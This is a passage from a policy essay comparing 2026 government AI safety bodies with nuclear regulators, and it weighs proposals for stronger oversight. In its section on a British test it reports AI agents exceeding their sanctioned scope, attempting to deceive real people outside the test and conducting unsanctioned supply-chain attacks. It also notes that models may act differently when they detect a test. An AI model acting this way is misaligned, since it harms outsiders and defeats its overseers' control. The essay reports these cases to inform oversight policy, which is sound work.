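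Salazar ordered the original split about eight months before the independent commission reported. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposes the merger, is therefore wrong to argue that the split followed the commission's finding of dangerous conflicts of interest (NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). But critics of the merger still have a good argument, based on Carrigan's findings. The merger combines leasing with safety, where he saw the greater danger of conflict, and leaves out revenue collection, where he found that better coordination was most needed.

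## Government AI safety bodies

Governments have begun to test artificial intelligence for safety, mostly in departments that must also help the industry grow. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, called frontier models, so government testers mostly examine products that their governments neither own nor license. Of the main government bodies, only the European Union's can compel companies to act.

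### The American testing center

The Biden administration set up an AI testing group in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

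CAISSI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but no company or federal agency has to listen to them. The Commerce Department's own mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder also pays for AI safety research, so it may overrate the center's importance.)

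The government can block AI models. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on which officials and business leaders had influence with the president. The AEC's commissioners at least had their experts' written advice when they approved the Fermi reactor, whereas the officials who blocked Anthropic's models had no such formal duty to consider the testers' findings.

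The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because it disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that, according to two unnamed former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and attention, but it would also bring the testers closer to officials who want the United States to win an AI race.

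In June 2026, officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. The center had not resumed publishing by November. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking why in August. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had already asked the White House to let the center publish. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that its research helps American developers and warns them off unsafe Chinese models. Both evaluations he cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, although in 2024 the center, under its original name, had also published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Even this defender of the center therefore valued it partly for promotion.

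Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs three agencies to develop secret tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

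The administration finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not release the document, the test measures or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The government has good reason to hide the details of a cyber test, since attackers could learn from them, but it is harder to see why it has to hide how companies submit models.

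### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the institute's evidence as a way to unlock AI's benefits for "growth, better public services and national renewal". No law gives the institute powers over companies, which let it test their models voluntarily.

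The British institute is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISSI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, mainly because it counts only CAISSI's regular $10 million a year and excludes a temporary government loan. The British institute also has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their models in mid-2026, they listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISSI.

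The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission's digital policy department. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require developers to reduce serious risks. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

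The AI Office also has a duty to support AI development and adoption in Europe, and the Commission is trying to raise €200 billion of investment in AI. The AI Office is therefore both the strongest regulator of these bodies and the one most like the AEC, because the same organization promotes AI and has binding power over it. The Commission has less at stake in any single model than the AEC had in a reactor, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. That could change if the Commission succeeds in building up European developers.

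### The autumn announcements

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to assess both, and has an independent board committee receive the results and make sure problems get fixed. The accord is not legally binding, but the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

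Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the utilities' own inspection body, which had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC intervened. The accord's auditors have no regulator to back them, but they have one advantage over the utilities' inspectors, because a named committee of directors has to hear them.

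Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reprints his announcement, which tasks the Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting Americans' interests. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force is also supposed to review how the government learns about AI breaches and hacks, and to recommend improvements that need no new powers. The Force's report on the government's role is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

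The Force's first duty is therefore promotion, and safety is part of its second. Clayton sees no conflict. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high," because foreign rivals would then create dangers that the country could not control. The AEC made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The argument was not foolish, but a body that accepts it will find it hard to recommend a delay.

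| Body | Who chooses its head? | Who pays? | Can it compel information? | Can it stop a model? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The administration | Congress | No | No | No model reviews since June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its department | The UK government | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Yes | Yes, in the EU, through the Commission | In part |
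| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Federal government | Only through its leaders' own agencies | Only through its leaders' own agencies | First report due in early 2027 |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | Only what the company agrees to | No | They report to the company's board |

The American bodies' responsibilities can also overlap or leave gaps. CNN found little agreement inside the White House about who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI.

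### A British test, from July to October

The UK institute has the best publishing record of the three testing bodies, so one of its findings is a fair test of what a body without legal powers can do. On 25 July 2026 it began a routine evaluation of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human help. The agents had to break into three connected networks that the institute had built to imitate real ones. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. OpenAI later reported that the institute had identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what they were supposed to do. Two involved OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's model. According to RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026), the other model was Anthropic's Mythos 5, and agents had tried to deceive real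 people outside the test.

The British institute needed the companies' consent to test their models as it did, and a company can stop cooperating. None of the big developers seems to have done so, perhaps because a good report from a government tester is useful to them. By contrast, the NRC can require data as a condition of a license, and the Board has a legal right to whatever access it considers necessary, although DOE has recently resisted it.

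The institute had to decide for itself how serious the result was. An NRC inspector would have compared the event with the terms of a license, and the Board's staff would have asked whether the plant still provided adequate protection. The institute had no such standard, so it could describe the behavior but could not find that a company had violated anything.

On 3 August, nine days after the test began, the institute told OpenAI. A licensing regulator could then have ordered OpenAI to restrict the model until the company explained what had happened. The Board could have set a deadline for a written report, and the Secretary of Energy would have been legally required to meet it. The institute could only share what it knew and ask for help.

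The institute published a blog post and a technical report the next day. By contrast, the AEC released its experts' letter on the Fermi reactor only after months of argument, and the Board must show DOE a draft before it issues a recommendation. The institute's lack of formal powers may even have made it faster, because it had no legal procedure to follow. But nobody had to accept or reject its findings, and OpenAI gave its own public account voluntarily.

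The institute responded mostly by changing its own methods. It worked with the software platform GitHub to remove material that an agent had left there. It also tightened agents' access to the internet and added monitoring that could stop them in real time, according to SecurityBrief UK. On 1 October it published an update on these security changes and the remaining work, according to the list of posts on the AI Security Institute website. The institute had run a hazardous experiment, judged what went wrong and chosen the remedy, so in this small way it was regulating itself.

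The companies had no obligation to change their models. That may have been the right outcome, since the institute stressed that it had tested configurations the public couldn't buy. But a regulator could have required the companies to show that the public versions would behave differently.

A later case shows why the timing of safety findings matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. On 28 September, after customers had been using the model for over three weeks, the institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software other people would install. The dates don't show when the institute or OpenAI first knew, and OpenAI had added protections to the released version. Still,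 a company that needed a license would have had to address such a finding before releasing the model.

### Private models and the AEC's civilian role

The AEC's treatment of commercial reactors is the closest nuclear precedent for cases in which a private company builds a model and the government wants the industry to succeed. Commissioner Vance worried about delaying an important program, and Clayton worried about not being first. Both worries lead officials to accept an unresolved safety question because waiting also has drawbacks.

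The AEC had more power over reactors than the American government claims over AI, since no plant could run without an AEC license. Outsiders could also challenge the AEC's decisions in hearings and in court. CAISI issues no licenses that anyone could contest, and it no longer publishes the reviews that might help critics work out what to ask. In that respect, people who worry about a private AI model in the United States are in much the same position as the neighbors of a weapons plant were in the 1970s.

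The lack of licensing also makes the 1974 remedy hard to copy. In 1974, Congress could move a large and experienced licensing staff into a new agency. CAISI is a small office with no regulatory authority to transfer. A law that only moved CAISI would separate promotion from testing but would not create a system of regulation.

### AI that governments run themselves

Governments also operate AI, and the weapons complex is the better comparison for that role. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A month earlier, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

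The fact sheet assigns responsibility for safety to commanders, directors and agency heads, in a chain that ends with the president. It names no outside safety body. This is self-regulation, as at the weapons plants before 1988. The memorandum replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that set more detailed limits on how agencies could use AI but also left agencies to enforce most of them.

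The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or modifying an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves first. Commanders clearly need this rule, but the developer may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault and would then need the operator's permission to switch the system off.

A few bodies outside the operating units provide some oversight. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, but Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. Inspectors general can investigate, GAO can audit, and the congressional armed services and intelligence committees can demand briefings. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews some counterterrorism programs, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 after Trump dismissed its Democratic members. None of these bodies is responsible for judging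 whether a particular AI system is safe before an agency uses it. Outside oversight of the nuclear weapons plants was similarly scattered before Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

DOE is also building AI systems. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, which directs the Secretary of Energy to use the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up science. It includes a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform", according to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025). In a closed loop, the AI proposes an experiment, equipment carries it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. DOE will decide how much freedom to give such a system around hazardous materials. If the system affected safety at a defense nuclear facility, the Board could probably ask about it, provided DOE let it see the documents, but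 the Board has no authority over AI in general.

The plutonium plants caused documented harm over decades, while there is no similar public record for government AI. Much of what agencies use AI for, such as summarizing documents, poses little danger. The two are alike in their incentives and secrecy. If something serious did go wrong with a classified AI system, the operating agency would know first and could decide how long to wait before telling anyone.

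Under the June order, the director of the NSA sets the standard for which private models are dangerous enough to examine and then judges models by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no one outside the agency would catch an error. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, which the article doesn't raise. Its work includes breaking into foreign computers, so a model that is unusually good at this is both a threat to the country and a tool the agency would like to have. The NSA may well judge such models accurately, since nobody in government knows more about the subject, but it has a reason to want them built.

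### Proposals for something stronger

The best-known appeal to nuclear precedent came from the industry. In the 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence", Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect and audit the most powerful AI. The IAEA is an odd model for anyone worried about conflicting duties, because its founding statute gives it the job of both promoting peaceful nuclear energy and inspecting for misuse.

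Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI developers should have to show that the chance of a disaster is below a stated level before they release a system, just as reactor owners have to justify their designs. This would put the burden of proof on the company. That burden mattered in the Davis-Besse case, where the NRC let a damaged reactor keep running because the agency lacked proof of danger.

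A separate regulator would have the strengths and weaknesses of the NRC. It could refuse approval, and its staff would have no stake in a launch date. It might also keep demanding more studies, as critics say the NRC does, while foreign companies kept developing AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that licensing would also concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, and that governments should focus on making society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

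Congress has considered weaker measures. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorize $100 million for CAISSI, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. According to Transformer, companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft stalled because it would also have overridden state AI laws. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of where in government it belongs. Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, but companies could still refuse to give it access.

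Some lawmakers have talked about moving the center to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department, because Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. DOE has supercomputers and staff who are used to handling secrets. But it also has its own AI program to deliver, the Genesis Mission, so the center's testers would be in much the same position as the AEC's reactor reviewers, who worked for the agency that promoted reactors. The Pentagon has the same problem because it is one of the AI industry's most eager customers. The State Department has less to promote, but it also has less technical expertise.

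An advisory board would be easier to create than a regulator. Congress could give it access to test results, including classified ones, and require the Secretary of Commerce or a company's board to respond publicly to its recommendations by a fixed date. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would need only a short addition to do something like this. A private company has less to fear from a congressional committee than a Secretary of Energy does, but more to fear from a lawsuit. If the company rejected a written warning and the predicted harm followed, the victims' lawyers would tell the jury about the rejection. The nuclear Board's experience suggests that the law would have to guard against unfilled seats and disputes over access in particular.

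The federation's article proposes a smaller change for the NSA's process. Research centers with long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluation standards, while federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centers take no money from AI developers, but the Defense Department would pick the assessors, and it pays for much of their work. Brookhaven's engineers were also independent of the reactor companies, and the AEC still did not publish their 1965 accident estimates.

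The opposite approach is to keep evaluators close to the developers, so they can see a model before its release and ask the people who made it how it works. The British institute's results are the best argument for this. The developers do most of the research, so a tester they distrust may learn little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have been promoting private evaluation firms for much the same reason, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop them. The field is also so small that good evaluators have often worked for the companies they now examine. The AEC's first reviewers had the same problem, and the White House's dismissal of Burns shows that such ties can also be used as a reason to remove someone.

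### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear power began as a government monopoly, but in AI, private companies own the models, most of the computers and much of the expertise, and the government is a customer. Regulators could still require access by law, as the EU does. But they would have to hire from an industry that pays far more than they can, and they would depend on its research for longer than the NRC depended on DOE's.

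AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The NRC finished its review of a small reactor in 14 months this year, which it considered fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within a few months of each other, so a model would be replaced before a review that long was finished. This is a stronger argument against copying the NRC's procedures than against having a regulator. The AEC faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run, and it continued to license them.

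There is no agreed definition of a safe AI model. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard has no numerical threshold either, but the agency can apply hundreds of specific rules under it, such as the limit on how hot fuel tubes may get. AI evaluators mostly measure what a model can do or how it behaves in a test, and neither gives the chance of serious harm in use. Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests check only whether an agent finished its task, and can miss a huge mistake along the way. In a new chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, models usually answered questions even when they had recognized them as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Evaluators can measure that rate, but no rule sets a maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does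 not establish reliability.

This gap may exist partly because there is no regulator. Having to defend decisions in hearings pushed the AEC's civilian staff to write standards. An AI regulator that had to defend a refusal in court would quickly learn which of its tests convinced a judge.

The most serious difference is that anyone with a model's files can copy it, while a reactor stays where its owner built it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, made this argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", writing that AI is math and code, not a scarce material like plutonium. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, no regulator can recall every copy. An American license would also do little about models that people download from Chinese companies. Andreessen takes this as a reason to give up on control, but it could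 equally be a reason to examine the most capable models before release, because a regulator who finds a fault later can't order a model shut down the way the NRC ordered Peach Bottom shut down.

AI is easier to oversee than nuclear power in one way. Evaluators can run the actual AI system thousands of times before public release, whereas reactor regulators could not test emergency cooling on a working power plant. The British institute found 19 troubling events in a single exercise. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a simulated network leaves out much of the real world, but evaluators can still collect evidence in weeks that reactor regulators waited decades for, provided that companies give them access to the model and enough time to test it.
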